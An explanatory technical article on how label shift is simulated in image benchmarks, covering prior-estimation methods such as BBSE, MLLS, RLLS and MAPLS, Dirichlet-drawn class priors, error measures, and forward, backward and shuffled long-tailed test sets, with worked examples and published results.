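# Simulating label shift in image benchmarks: Dirichlet priors, long-tailed orderings and the ratio of out-of-distribution to in-distribution data

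## What is label shift, and why are test sets built to imitate it?

Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs between a classifier's training data and the data it is later used on, while the distribution of images within each class stays the same. A classifier here is a program that takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, with the scores adding up to 1. Researchers who study label shift usually simulate it by taking a benchmark, a public collection of labelled images such as CIFAR or ImageNet, and resampling its test images until the class proportions differ from those in training.

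Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give a chest X-ray example. A clinic trains a pneumonia classifier in August on records in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, the classifier flags 5% of the week's patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer, but more patients have it. Because the disease was very rare in the training data, the classifier probably tends to label doubtful cases as healthy, so the real rate may well be above 5%.

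If the clinic instead buys a new scanner that makes brighter pictures, the images within each class change, so this isn't label shift. Label shift also differs from covariate shift, the better-known assumption, under which the mix of images changes but a given image still has the same probability of belonging to each class. That assumption fails in an outbreak, because the same shadow on the lung is more likely to be pneumonia in January than it was in August. Label shift suits problems in which the class produces the image, as a disease produces a shadow, but it is still an assumption that real deployments can break.

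The source is the classifier's training data, and the target is the data it is tested or used on. With K classes, the vector c holds the class proportions in the source and π holds those in the target; each is a class prior. Label shift means that π differs from c while p(x|y), the distribution of images x given the class y, stays the same. The importance weight of a class is its target proportion divided by its source proportion, w = π/c, so a class with a weight of 3 is three times as common in the target as in the source. Every class in the target must also occur in the source, because otherwise computing its weight would mean dividing by zero.

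That last condition rules out new classes, but new classes do appear in practice. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, give the example of COVID-19, for which a diagnostic system trained on previously known diseases has no class. They define open-set label shift as label shift with one additional class, K+1, which is absent from the labelled source data but can make up any share of the target data. Ordinary, closed-set label shift is the special case in which the extra class is absent from the target too. In image benchmarks, images of the K known classes are in-distribution (ID) data, and the extra class holds all other images, which are out-of-distribution (OOD) data.

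The extra class makes the problem much harder, because if its images can look like those of any known class, no amount of unlabelled data is enough to determine how many of them there are. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton prove that the target prior can be determined only if some region of the image space is free of the new class and still allows the known classes to be told apart. That condition isn't always enough, but either of two stronger ones is: that the new class never overlaps with the known ones, or that each known class has some images that could not have come from any other class, old or new.

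### Correcting a classifier's scores

If π is known, a line of algebra adapts the classifier, with no retraining. Write fⱼ(x) for the score that the classifier gives to class j, and suppose that the scores are the true source probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the source probability of class j given image x is p(x|j)·cⱼ divided by the overall probability of x in the source. The target probability is p(x|j)·πⱼ divided by the overall probability of x in the target. The factor p(x|j) is the same in both, so it cancels when we divide one by the other. What remains is πⱼ/cⱼ, times a factor that is equal for every class and drops out once the scores add up to 1 again:

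gⱼ(x) = (πⱼ/cⱼ)·fⱼ(x) / Σₗ (πₗ/cₗ)·fₗ(x)

The method is to multiply each score by its weight and renormalise. Suppose a program that sorts pet photos into cats, dogs and rabbits was trained on equal numbers of each, and is then used in an animal shelter where 60% of the animals are dogs. For one blurry photo, its scores are 0.50 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.20 for rabbit.

| Class | Source share c | Target share π | Weight π/c | Original score | Score × weight | Corrected score |
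|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Dog | 1/3 | 0.60 | 1.8 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Rabbit | 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The weighted scores add up to 0.87, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The prediction changes from cat to dog, even though the photo and the network are the same. The change can be large for rare classes. In the pneumonia example, if the true rate has risen from 0.1% to 5%, an X-ray that the August classifier scored at 2% gets a corrected score of about 52%.

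How much the correction improves accuracy depends on the shift. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) estimated π from unlabelled test images and applied the correction. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, accuracy rose by a median of nearly 6 percentage points under their most uneven simulated shift and by less than 1 point under the mildest. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it rose by about 21 points even under the mildest shift. The shift alone can hardly explain that gain, and much of it probably came from correcting the classifier's existing bias towards some classes. A rise in accuracy after correction is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that a method has measured the shift well.

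An older alternative is to retrain the classifier, counting each training image in proportion to its weight. Alexandari and colleagues left it out, partly because of the computation it requires and partly because importance weighting had worked less well than expected with deep networks. Newer work, such as *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025), still usually corrects the outputs instead.

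### Estimating the target prior without labels

In practice, π is unknown because the target images have no labels, as with the animal shelter's photos. Four methods for estimating it recur in the benchmark literature, and all of them need only a trained classifier, some labelled source images held back from training, and the unlabelled target images.

Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), introduced by Lipton and colleagues, uses the classifier's typical mistakes to estimate the weights. Under label shift, the classifier mistakes dogs for cats at the same rate in source and target. The held-back images therefore give a confusion matrix, a table of how often each prediction goes with each true class, and inverting it turns the target's prediction counts into weights. For instance, if a program catches 90% of pneumonia cases, wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients, and flags 22% of this week's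 patients, then 20% of this week's patients must have pneumonia, since 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.22.

When the matrix comes from few images, or the classifier can barely separate two classes, inverting it turns small errors in the counts into large errors in the weights. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed RLLS, a regularised form of BBSE. RLLS solves the same equations with a penalty on the distance of the weights from 1, and can shrink the result further towards 1 when target images are scarce.

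Maximum Likelihood Label Shift (MLLS) goes back to an algorithm that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. It starts with a guess at π (usually the source prior), corrects the scores of every target image with the formula above, takes the average of the corrected scores as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. The algorithm is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way of fitting a model with hidden variables. Alexandari and colleagues proved that the likelihood it maximises is concave, so every local maximum is also a global maximum.

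*Label Shift Estimation for Class-Imbalance Problem*, by Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues, presents MAPLS, which adds a Dirichlet prior to MLLS. The prior is a probability distribution over possible values of π that represents what we believe before seeing any target images. In the simplest form of MAPLS, each new estimate of π is λ times the average corrected score plus 1 − λ times the uniform value 1/K. A companion rule sets λ from the data.

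RLLS pulls its estimate of the label shift towards "no shift", while MAPLS, in this simple form, pulls its estimate towards "all classes equal". These targets are the same if the source is balanced, but differ if it is long-tailed, with a few large classes and many small ones. In the long-tailed case, a test set whose class proportions happen to lie near one target will make the method that pulls towards it look better than it is.

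The weakness of MLLS is that it needs a calibrated classifier, one whose scores match the real frequencies, so that among images with a score of 0.7 for "cat" about 70% are cats. Neural networks are usually overconfident. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Alexandari and colleagues, under the most uneven shift and with 8,000 images, MLLS on raw scores had a median error of 0.00795, against 0.00092 for the version of BBSE that uses the full scores. After a recalibration that also adjusts a separate offset for each class, the error of MLLS fell to 0.00022. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) later showed that MLLS converges to the true weights as the data grow if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. It also showed that the advantage of MLLS over BBSE comes from information lost when BBSE reduces the scores to a confusion matrix. In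 its experiments, MLLS had errors 2 to 10 times lower than BBSE, depending on the size of the shift.

In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) still describe confusion matrices and expectation-maximisation as the two dominant approaches, and they consider expectation-maximisation with bias-corrected calibration the best earlier method. Their own method counts the images on which the classifier is most confident, then updates the prior one image at a time. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits), the same two datasets that Lipton and colleagues used in 2018.

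### Why an ordinary test set won't do

The standard CIFAR and ImageNet test sets have the same number of images in every class, and their training sets are almost as balanced. When c and π are both uniform, every true weight is 1. A method that ignores the data and always outputs "no shift" then gets a perfect score, and a method that estimates the weights from the data can only do worse. Lipton and colleagues point out that vision systems are commonly trained on balanced classes, although the class distribution in real tasks is rarely uniform.

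Collecting a natural test set from a real deployment would fix the mismatch, but somebody would have to label it before anyone knew the true π. The test set also has only one prior, so if MLLS beats BBSE on it, we can't tell whether MLLS is better in general or whether those particular class proportions suited it.

Resampling gets around both problems cheaply. The researcher already has the labels of the test images and simply hides them from the method. She picks a π, draws images from each class in those proportions, and compares the method's estimate with the π that she picked. Then she picks another. Lipton and colleagues used three recipes:

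- knock-out shift removes a fraction of one class from the training and validation data
- tweak-one shift gives one class a chosen share and splits the rest evenly among the others
- Dirichlet shift draws the whole vector of proportions at random, with one parameter to set how uneven it tends to be

Alexandari and colleagues ran 100 trials for each Dirichlet setting on CIFAR-10, using ten trained networks with ten draws each. That is far more trials than any natural data collection provides. Ye and colleagues criticized most earlier tests for using only balanced sources and small datasets, and added ImageNet-scale tests with long-tailed source and target sets.

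All the images of a class come from the same pool whatever π is, so p(x|y) stays fixed by construction. The tests can therefore show how well a method handles label shift when p(x|y) is fixed, but not whether that assumption holds in practice.

### Measuring the error, and the shift itself

The usual score for an estimate is the mean squared error of the weights over the K classes:

error = (1/K) · Σⱼ (wⱼ − ŵⱼ)²

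where ŵⱼ is the estimated weight and wⱼ the true one. Suppose that a method puts the shelter at 20% cats, 50% dogs and 30% rabbits. Its weights are 0.6, 1.5 and 0.9, the true ones are 0.3, 1.8 and 0.9, and the error is (0.09 + 0.09 + 0)/3 = 0.06.

Is 0.06 good? The number means little until we know what a lazy answer would have scored. The laziest is to assume that nothing has changed and set every weight to 1, and the resulting do-nothing error is the mean of (wⱼ − 1)². For a balanced source cⱼ = 1/K, so wⱼ = K·πⱼ, and expanding the square gives

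(1/K) · Σⱼ (K·πⱼ − 1)² = K·Σⱼ πⱼ² − 2 + 1 = K·Σⱼ πⱼ² − 1

In the shelter this is 3 × (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.09) − 1 = 0.38, so an estimate with an error of 0.06 has removed most of the shift. The formula depends only on the class proportions, so anyone can calculate how severe a simulated test set is before running a model. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues use nearly the same measure of shift in their theory, Σπ²/c, which equals the do-nothing error plus 1 when the source is balanced.

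The do-nothing error is 0 when the target is also balanced, 1 when half of the classes vanish and the rest share the target equally, and K − 1 when a single class takes everything. That maximum is 9 for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet's thousand classes. In one tweak-one test on MNIST, Alexandari and colleagues gave a single digit 90% of the target, for a do-nothing error of about 7.1. In another they cut that digit to 1%, for a do-nothing error of about 0.09. Calibrated MLLS with 8,000 images had median errors of 0.00028 and 0.00052, respectively. These errors are similar in size, but the do-nothing error was about eighty times larger in the first test.

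Two shifts that are equally severe in this sense can affect accuracy differently. Under label shift the recall of each class, the share of its images that the uncorrected classifier gets right, stays the same, as Zhang and colleagues note, and overall accuracy is the average of the recalls weighted by π. If the recalls are 95% for cats, 90% for dogs and 60% for rabbits, a target with 60% cats, 30% dogs and 10% rabbits gives an accuracy of 90%. Swapping the shares of cats and rabbits lowers the accuracy to 72.5%, although the do-nothing error is 0.38 in both cases.

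When the source is unbalanced, the short formula no longer applies, and one has to average (πⱼ/cⱼ − 1)² directly. Rare source classes then dominate the average, because dividing by a small cⱼ inflates the weight. Alexandari and colleagues also tested on retinal photographs in five grades, from healthy to severe disease. They cut the healthy share from 73% in the source to 50% and kept the relative proportions of the other grades. Those shares give a do-nothing error of about 0.60. BBSE based on hard predictions had a median error of 1.84 with 500 images, about three times the do-nothing error, and was still above it at 0.82 with 1,500 images. Calibrated MLLS, with a class-specific offset, scored 0.40 and 0.19 respectively.

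## How does a Dirichlet draw set the class proportions of a test set?

Each draw from a Dirichlet distribution is a list of K proportions that add up to 1, so it can serve directly as a class prior. Most label-shift tests use the symmetric form, which has a single concentration parameter, α. Draws tend to be more uneven when α is smaller.

Building a test set takes four steps:

1. Draw π. For each class, take a random number from a gamma distribution with shape α, then divide every number by their total.
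2. Multiply each share by the intended size of the test set and round down to get a count for each class.
3. Pick that many images of each class at random from the benchmark's test images.
4. Hide the labels, run the methods, record their errors, and start again with a new π.

Suppose the gamma numbers for the animal shelter's three classes are 0.3 for cats, 1.2 for dogs and 0.9 for rabbits. They add up to 2.4, so the shares are 12.5%, 50% and 37.5%, and a test set of 400 photos has 50 cats, 200 dogs and 150 rabbits.

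Papers differ in how they turn π into a test set. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* rounds down as above. Lipton and colleagues sample images with replacement according to π, so the test set's proportions differ a little from π by chance. Zhang and colleagues never reuse an image and take the largest test set that the drawn π allows. Each class has a limited number of images, so this test set can be small when one class dominates.

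The probability density of a prior π is proportional to

π₁^(α−1) · π₂^(α−1) · … · π_K^(α−1)

At α = 1 every exponent is zero, so all priors are equally likely. Papers sometimes call this case "uniform", which refers to the distribution over priors; a typical draw is far from balanced. When α is above 1, the density falls to zero as any class's share approaches zero, and the draws cluster around equal shares. When α is below 1, the density rises without limit as a share approaches zero, so a typical draw has a few big classes and many that are nearly empty.

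### Which values of α do researchers use?

Later label-shift papers take this test from Lipton and colleagues. On MNIST, they kept the source classes balanced and drew the target class proportions with α = 0.1, 1 and 10. On CIFAR-10, they set α to every power of ten from 0.001 to 1,000, with 20 draws for each value.

They also tested knock-out and tweak-one shift alongside Dirichlet shift. They applied knock-out shift to the digit 5 in MNIST to test whether their method could detect a shift. For tweak-one shift on CIFAR-10, they varied the chosen class's share ρ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and averaged over all ten choices of class. If the source is balanced, the do-nothing error of a tweak-one target is (Kρ − 1)²/(K − 1), which can be compared with the error of a Dirichlet draw. With ten classes, a Dirichlet draw at α = 1 is on average as severe as giving one class 37% of the images. The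 equivalent share is 74% at α = 0.1 and 19% at α = 10.

Tweak-one shift is easier to interpret because ρ specifies the shift exactly. But its target priors always give one class a different proportion and split the remainder equally among the others, so a method could do well on these priors and badly on others. Dirichlet draws can produce any prior, but α sets the severity of the shift only on average.

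Zhang and colleagues kept the Dirichlet parameter values 0.1, 1 and 10 for their main comparisons and made 50 draws at each. The large-scale tests of MAPLS used 1 and 10. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* used values from 1 to 3 on CIFAR-100 and averaged 100 trials. Over that narrow range, the expected do-nothing error falls from 0.98 to 0.33. Over the range that Lipton and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, it falls from 8.9, where one class makes up nearly the whole test set, to 0.0009, where there is practically no shift.

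### How uneven is a typical draw?

By symmetry, every class has the same mean share, 1/K. The variance of a share is

Var(πⱼ) = (K − 1) / (K²·(Kα + 1))

This is a standard property of the Dirichlet distribution, and the expected do-nothing error follows from it in one step. With a balanced source, the weight K·πⱼ has a mean of 1, so the expected do-nothing error is simply the variance of a weight:

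expected do-nothing error = K²·Var(πⱼ) = (K − 1)/(Kα + 1)

A second way to express the same thing is the effective number of classes, 1/Σπⱼ². This equals K when all classes are the same size and 1 when a single class takes everything. The do-nothing error is K·Σπⱼ² − 1, so the effective number is K divided by (do-nothing error + 1). Putting in the expected error gives

effective number of classes ≈ (Kα + 1)/(α + 1)

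The result is approximate, and a little low, because the average of a reciprocal is larger than the reciprocal of the average.

| Classes (K) | α | Expected do-nothing error | Effective number of classes | Average share of the largest class | Classes with under a tenth of the mean share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 66% | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.82 | 5.5 | 29% | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.089 | 9.2 | 15% | 0 |
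| 100 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 10 | 21% | 66 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.98 | 51 | 5.2% | 9 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.099 | 91 | 2.0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 92 | 3.9% | 660 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.00 | 500 | 0.75% | 95 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.100 | 909 | 0.24% | 0 |

The last two columns also follow from the Dirichlet distribution. At α = 1 the average largest share is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K)/K, but the other values need numerical integration.

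Single draws differ widely from these averages. Zhang and colleagues give one ten-class example for each of six values of α. Here are the class shares in each example, sorted from largest to smallest, with the draw's do-nothing error against a balanced source.

| α | Class shares in one draw (%) | Do-nothing error of this draw | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44.3, 23.9, 16.1, 14.4, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 2.00 | 4.5 |
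| 0.5 | 69.3, 8.4, 7.4, 5.7, 4.3, 2.5, 1.1, 1.0, 0.1, 0.1 | 3.99 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 46.4, 18.6, 11.8, 8.4, 6.6, 2.5, 2.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.2 | 1.77 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 20.3, 16.5, 14.6, 9.8, 9.1, 8.7, 6.3, 6.0, 4.9, 3.8 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 18.8, 12.2, 11.6, 10.6, 9.4, 8.7, 8.5, 8.4, 7.1, 4.7 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 13.0, 13.0, 11.5, 10.4, 10.2, 10.2, 10.2, 8.8, 7.0, 5.8 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The draw at α = 0.5 happens to be twice as severe as the one at α = 0.1. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the do-nothing error of a single draw has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of about 2, so two papers that each made a handful of draws at this setting may have tested quite different shifts. The average over 50 draws has a standard deviation of only about 0.3. A paper can also avoid the problem by reporting the do-nothing error of the priors it actually drew.

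### Does the same α mean the same shift on another dataset?

Values of α are partly comparable across datasets with different numbers of classes. When Kα is large, the expected do-nothing error is close to 1/α whatever the number of classes, and the effective number of classes is close to Kα/(α + 1), which is half of K at α = 1. At α = 1, and likewise at α = 10, the relative unevenness is therefore about the same on CIFAR-100 as on ImageNet, and fairly close on CIFAR-10.

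At α = 0.1, this does not hold for small K. With ten classes, Kα is only 1, and the expected error is 4.5 instead of a value near 10. The maximum for ten classes is 9. ImageNet needs an α of about 0.22 to get a shift as severe as the one CIFAR-10 gets at α = 0.1.

For any α, the largest class's share of the test set depends on the number of classes. At α = 1, that share averages 29% with ten classes but only 0.75% with a thousand. Relative to the mean share, the largest class is bigger with a thousand classes, at 7.5 times the mean compared with 2.9 times for ten. The number of nearly empty classes also changes: at α = 1, about a tenth of the classes get less than a tenth of the mean share, which is one class on CIFAR-10 and 95 on ImageNet.

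These differences affect which scores are informative. In a ten-class test at α = 0.1, a program that always names the biggest class is right 66% of the time on average, so high accuracy is easy to reach. When Zhang and colleagues corrected their classifier's scores at this setting, accuracy rose slightly, but recall averaged over classes dropped sharply because the corrected classifier rarely predicted the small classes. They consider average recall the more important measure when a test set has many minority classes. On ImageNet, the same α leaves an effective 92 classes, and always naming the biggest one is right only 4% of the time.

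### Does the formula match published scores?

The CIFAR-100 tests of MAPLS happen to provide a check on the formula. They include RLLS, which pulls its weights towards 1. On this dataset it pulled them all the way to 1, since correction left the classifier's accuracy unchanged to two decimals in every Dirichlet setting. The error of RLLS there is therefore the error of making no correction. With a balanced training set and α = 1, it was 0.99, 1.01 and 1.00 for test sets of 2,500, 5,000 and 7,500 images, and the formula gives 0.98. At α = 10 it was 0.104, 0.102 and 0.101, and the formula gives 0.099.

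Each of these numbers is an average over 50 draws, with a standard error of about 0.03 at α = 1 and 0.002 at α = 10. Rounding the counts down would also raise the error slightly, because every class loses half an image on average while the differences between classes stay the same. With 2,500 images, this alone would raise the error from 0.099 to 0.103.

Once the training set is long-tailed, α no longer determines the severity. The expected do-nothing error then has two parts:

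(1/K)·Σⱼ (1/(K·cⱼ) − 1)² + Var(πⱼ)·(1/K)·Σⱼ 1/cⱼ²

The first part is the error for a balanced test set, and α doesn't affect it. In the second part, dividing by small source shares inflates the random variation. In the same tests, with a CIFAR-100 training set whose largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest, RLLS had an error of about 51 on a balanced test set, 56 to 58 at α = 10, and 108 to 121 at α = 1. Most of the shift at α = 10 therefore came from the training set's imbalance. Severity doubled between α = 10 and α = 1, compared with a tenfold increase when the source was balanced.

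### How α changes the gap between methods

The CIFAR-10 results of Zhang and colleagues show how much the choice of α matters to a comparison. Their simplest baseline counts the classifier's predictions and doesn't correct the counts for misclassification. With 2,500 validation images, its error was 0.0501 at α = 0.1, 0.0092 at α = 1 and 0.0013 at α = 10. These errors are all between 1.1% and 1.5% of the expected do-nothing errors, which are 4.5, 0.82 and 0.089. That makes sense, since a classifier that mislabels about a tenth of the images misses roughly a tenth of each class's change, and a tenth squared is 1%.

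By contrast, MLLS with a recalibration that adjusts each class separately had almost the same error at every α (0.0009, 0.0011 and 0.0010). Its remaining error presumably comes from the limited number of images and imperfect calibration, neither of which depends much on the size of the shift. The error of plain counting was 56 times that of MLLS at α = 0.1 but only about 1.3 times at α = 10, so a paper that reports only one of these settings could give a misleading picture of how much MLLS helps.

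The CIFAR-100 tests of MAPLS show a similar pattern for classification accuracy. With a balanced training set and 2,500 test images, correcting the scores with MLLS raised accuracy from 70.7% to 74.2% at α = 1 but lowered it slightly, from 70.6% to 70.3%, at α = 10. When there is little shift to correct, errors in the estimate can reduce accuracy more than the correction improves it.

Dirichlet draws may also favour estimators that assume a Dirichlet prior. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* proposes one such estimator, FMAPLS, a version of MAPLS that fits the Dirichlet parameters to the test data. The paper measures error by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for a perfect estimate and grows as the estimated prior departs from the true one. On CIFAR-100, with a training set whose largest class had five times as many images as its smallest,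 FMAPLS scored 0.043 at α = 1, against 0.062 for the best older method. At α = 3 the scores were 0.029 and 0.038. Guessing that all classes are equally common would score about 0.42 at α = 1 and 0.16 at α = 3.

FMAPLS also led on test sets with long-tailed class sizes in random order, by 0.053 to 0.069 in the most uneven setting. Its advantage therefore doesn't depend on Dirichlet draws, though they may increase it.

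### Why the expected inverse share is infinite at α ≤ 1

The Dirichlet draws so far have set the target's class proportions. Lipton and colleagues define Dirichlet shift as a draw of p(y), their symbol for the source label distribution, although their MNIST experiment keeps the source balanced and draws the target. Drawing the source is not equivalent to drawing the target, because the weight π/c has the source share in the denominator.

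For α above 1, the mean of 1/cⱼ over Dirichlet draws is (Kα − 1)/(α − 1). With ten classes, this is 11 at α = 10, close to the 10 that a balanced source would give, but it rises to 14.5 at α = 3 and 100 at α = 1.1. The density of a single share behaves like c^(α−1) near zero, so the mean of 1/c involves integrating c^(α−2), which diverges at zero when α is 1 or less. The do-nothing error contains 1/c², whose mean is infinite when α is 2 or less.

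If the training proportions are drawn with α = 1 and the test set is balanced, the expected severity is not finite. In practice, class counts are whole numbers, so the average computed over runs is finite as long as every class keeps at least one image. But that average depends mostly on the one or two runs with the smallest classes, and it changes with the size of the training set.

The inverse share 1/πⱼ is also the average number of test images we must draw, one at a time, to get the first image of class j. At α ≤ 1, the average of this number over priors is infinite, which means that some draws leave classes out of the test set altogether. Zhang and colleagues note that this happens at α = 0.1. The recall of an absent class can't be measured, so any average of recalls has to skip it.

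### What if α differs between classes?

A symmetric Dirichlet distribution gives every class the same chance of being large. In real test data, some classes may be predictably more common, such as those that were already common in training. An asymmetric Dirichlet distribution allows for this by giving each class its own αⱼ. If A is the sum of all the αⱼ, the share of class j has mean mⱼ = αⱼ/A and variance mⱼ(1 − mⱼ)/(A + 1).

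Yang, Xu and colleagues use Dirichlet distributions in *DirMixE*, an extended version of their 2024 conference paper, to prepare a classifier for unknown test proportions. They model the prior π as a mixture, picking one of several Dirichlet distributions at random, each with its own vector of αⱼ values, and then drawing π from it. Switching between distributions can change π greatly, such as from a long-tailed test set to the reverse, while draws from the same distribution vary less. The network has a shared part and a separate "expert" part for each distribution. Training minimizes the average loss over the drawn priors, with an extra penalty for priors on which the loss is worse than average.

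Yang and colleagues point out that earlier methods of this kind trained each expert for one fixed set of proportions, a special case where the draws don't vary. They argue that a fixed set misses the small variations around each profile.

Multiplying every αⱼ by the same number leaves the mean shares unchanged but alters how far the draws scatter around them. For a balanced source, write D for the do-nothing error of the mean profile. The expected do-nothing error of a draw is then

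D + (K − 1 − D)/(A + 1)

Take the shelter's profile of 10% cats, 60% dogs and 30% rabbits, for which D is 0.38.

| α for cats, dogs, rabbits | Sum A | Mean share of dogs | Standard deviation of that share | Expected do-nothing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 1 | 60% | 35 points | 1.19 |
| 1, 6, 3 | 10 | 60% | 15 points | 0.53 |
| 10, 60, 30 | 100 | 60% | 5 points | 0.40 |

With the last vector, nearly every draw is close to the mean class proportions, while with the first, a test set may well consist mostly of rabbits. The raw class counts of a long-tailed CIFAR-100 training set add up to thousands, so using them as the αⱼ produces draws that hardly vary. Scaling them to average 1 reduces the sum to 100 and restores some variation. Reproducing an asymmetric test therefore requires knowing the sum of the vector as well as the relative sizes of its entries.

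### Changing the order of the images instead

A Dirichlet draw can also set when the images of each class appear. The procedure divides the test stream into equal stretches of time and draws a Dirichlet vector over them for each class. Each entry is the fraction of the class's images that go into that stretch. If α is small, most images of a class arrive close together. Every image still appears exactly once, so π for the whole test set does not change.

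This is a different test, even when papers label its setting with the same α. If the whole test set is balanced, its do-nothing error is 0 however the images are ordered, so a method that estimates one prior from all the images has no label shift to estimate. A method that adapts batch by batch still faces large swings in class proportions, and it can benefit from carrying its estimate over to the next batch because neighbouring batches resemble each other.

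In *AdapTable*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested the two kinds of change separately, on tabular data instead of images. In one experiment they made the classes unequal, with an imbalance ratio of 10. In the other, examples of the same class tended to arrive together. The methods they compared adapt a trained model to unlabelled data in batches of 64.

On a dataset about voting, LAME, one of the older methods, scored higher than the unadapted model when the classes were unequal, but much lower when they arrived in clumps. Its macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every class equal weight, was 58.7 against 52.3 with unequal classes and 38.0 against 62.2 with clumped ones. The gain is uncertain because there were only three runs and the standard errors were above 4 points, but the loss of 24 points is far too large to be noise. A test with unequal classes alone would have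 missed this loss. Kim and colleagues' own method, which carries a running estimate of the proportions from batch to batch, beat the unadapted model in both experiments, with 62.0 and 64.5.

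## What do forward and backward long-tailed test sets compare?

A Dirichlet draw gives a new prior every time. In a long-tailed test set, the class sizes follow a fixed curve, and the researcher chooses how steep it is and which classes come first. The usual curve is exponential:

nᵢ = n_max · R^(−(i−1)/(K−1))

Here nᵢ is the number of images in the i-th largest class, n_max is the size of the largest class, and R is the imbalance ratio. Each class is smaller than the one before it by the same factor, R^(1/(K−1)), so the smallest class has n_max/R images.

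CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class. With ten classes and R = 100, the factor is 1.67. This table shows the class sizes after applying the curve to both sets and rounding down, with the test classes arranged in three ways.

| Class | Training images | Forward test | Backward test | One shuffled test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 5,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 46 |
| Automobile | 2,997 | 599 | 16 | 215 |
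| Bird | 1,796 | 359 | 27 | 10 |
| Cat | 1,077 | 215 | 46 | 1,000 |
| Deer | 645 | 129 | 77 | 27 |
| Dog | 387 | 77 | 129 | 359 |
| Frog | 232 | 46 | 215 | 599 |
| Horse | 139 | 27 | 359 | 16 |
| Ship | 83 | 16 | 599 | 77 |
| Truck | 50 | 10 | 1,000 | 129 |

In a forward test set, the classes have the same ranking by size as in training. A backward test set reverses the ranking, so trucks, the rarest class in training, become the most common. A shuffled test set assigns the same ten sizes to the classes at random. Each test set has 2,478 images, 79% of them in the three largest classes.

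### Where the ordered test sets come from

Ye and colleagues took the forward and backward test sets from LADE, a method that Hong and colleagues published in 2021, and added the shuffled ones themselves. LADE comes from long-tailed recognition, which studies how to train a classifier on long-tailed data. Most work in that field tests on balanced data, so it covers only one kind of label shift, from a long-tailed source to a uniform target.

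Wei, Mao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Label Shift Correction for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition* that LADE needs the true test prior to correct its scores, and that users rarely know it. Later methods dropped that requirement, and their field became known as "test-agnostic" long-tailed recognition. SADE, from 2022, trains three "experts", each suited to different class proportions, and uses the unlabelled test images to weight them. BalPoE extended the idea in 2023. Yang and colleagues describe the test sets in this setting as ranging from long-tailed through nearly uniform to inversely long-tailed. Like Wei and colleagues, they assume that p(x|y) stays fixed, so this is a label shift problem.

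### What order does to an uncorrected classifier

The CIFAR-100 tests of MAPLS include classifiers without any correction. One was trained on a long-tailed set with R = 100 (500 images in the largest class and 5 in the smallest), and another on the full, balanced training set. The do-nothing errors below are again those of RLLS, which left its weights practically at 1 in these tests.

| Test set | Do-nothing error, long-tailed training | Accuracy, long-tailed training | Do-nothing error, balanced training | Accuracy, balanced training |
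|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, R = 50 | 0.09 | 67.3% | 1.09 | 69.1% |
| Balanced | 51 | 41.8% | 0 | 70.5% |
| Shuffled, R = 50 | 102 | 41.0% | 1.09 | 70.1% |
| Backward, R = 50 | 518 | 16.4% | 1.09 | 71.3% |

After long-tailed training, accuracy is 51 percentage points lower on the backward test than on the forward one. The network and its recall for each class are the same in both cases, but the forward test consists mostly of classes the network saw often in training, and the backward test mostly of classes it hardly saw. If recall fell steadily from about 90% for the largest training class to near zero for the smallest, accuracies on the forward, balanced and backward tests would all be close to those in the table.

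The forward score therefore makes the long-tailed classifier look almost as good as the balanced one (67.3% versus 69.1%), but the long-tailed classifier is 29 points behind on the balanced test.

Ye and colleagues found similar gaps on larger datasets. They used ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed selection of ImageNet's training images, and Places-LT, a similar selection from a dataset of scenes. With R = 25, uncorrected accuracy on ImageNet-LT was 62.6% on the forward test set, 45.3% on the balanced one and 26.6% on the backward one. On Places-LT, the figures were 41.3%, 27.9% and 15.5% in the same order.

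The do-nothing errors differ even more than the accuracies because the weights π/c vary much more in backward order. If the source and target both follow the exponential curve, the weights are exponential too. The largest weight is 100/50 = 2 times the smallest in forward order and 100 × 50 = 5,000 times the smallest in backward order. The rarest training class is about 87 times as common in the backward test set as it was in training, and squaring a few weights of that size gives an error in the hundreds.

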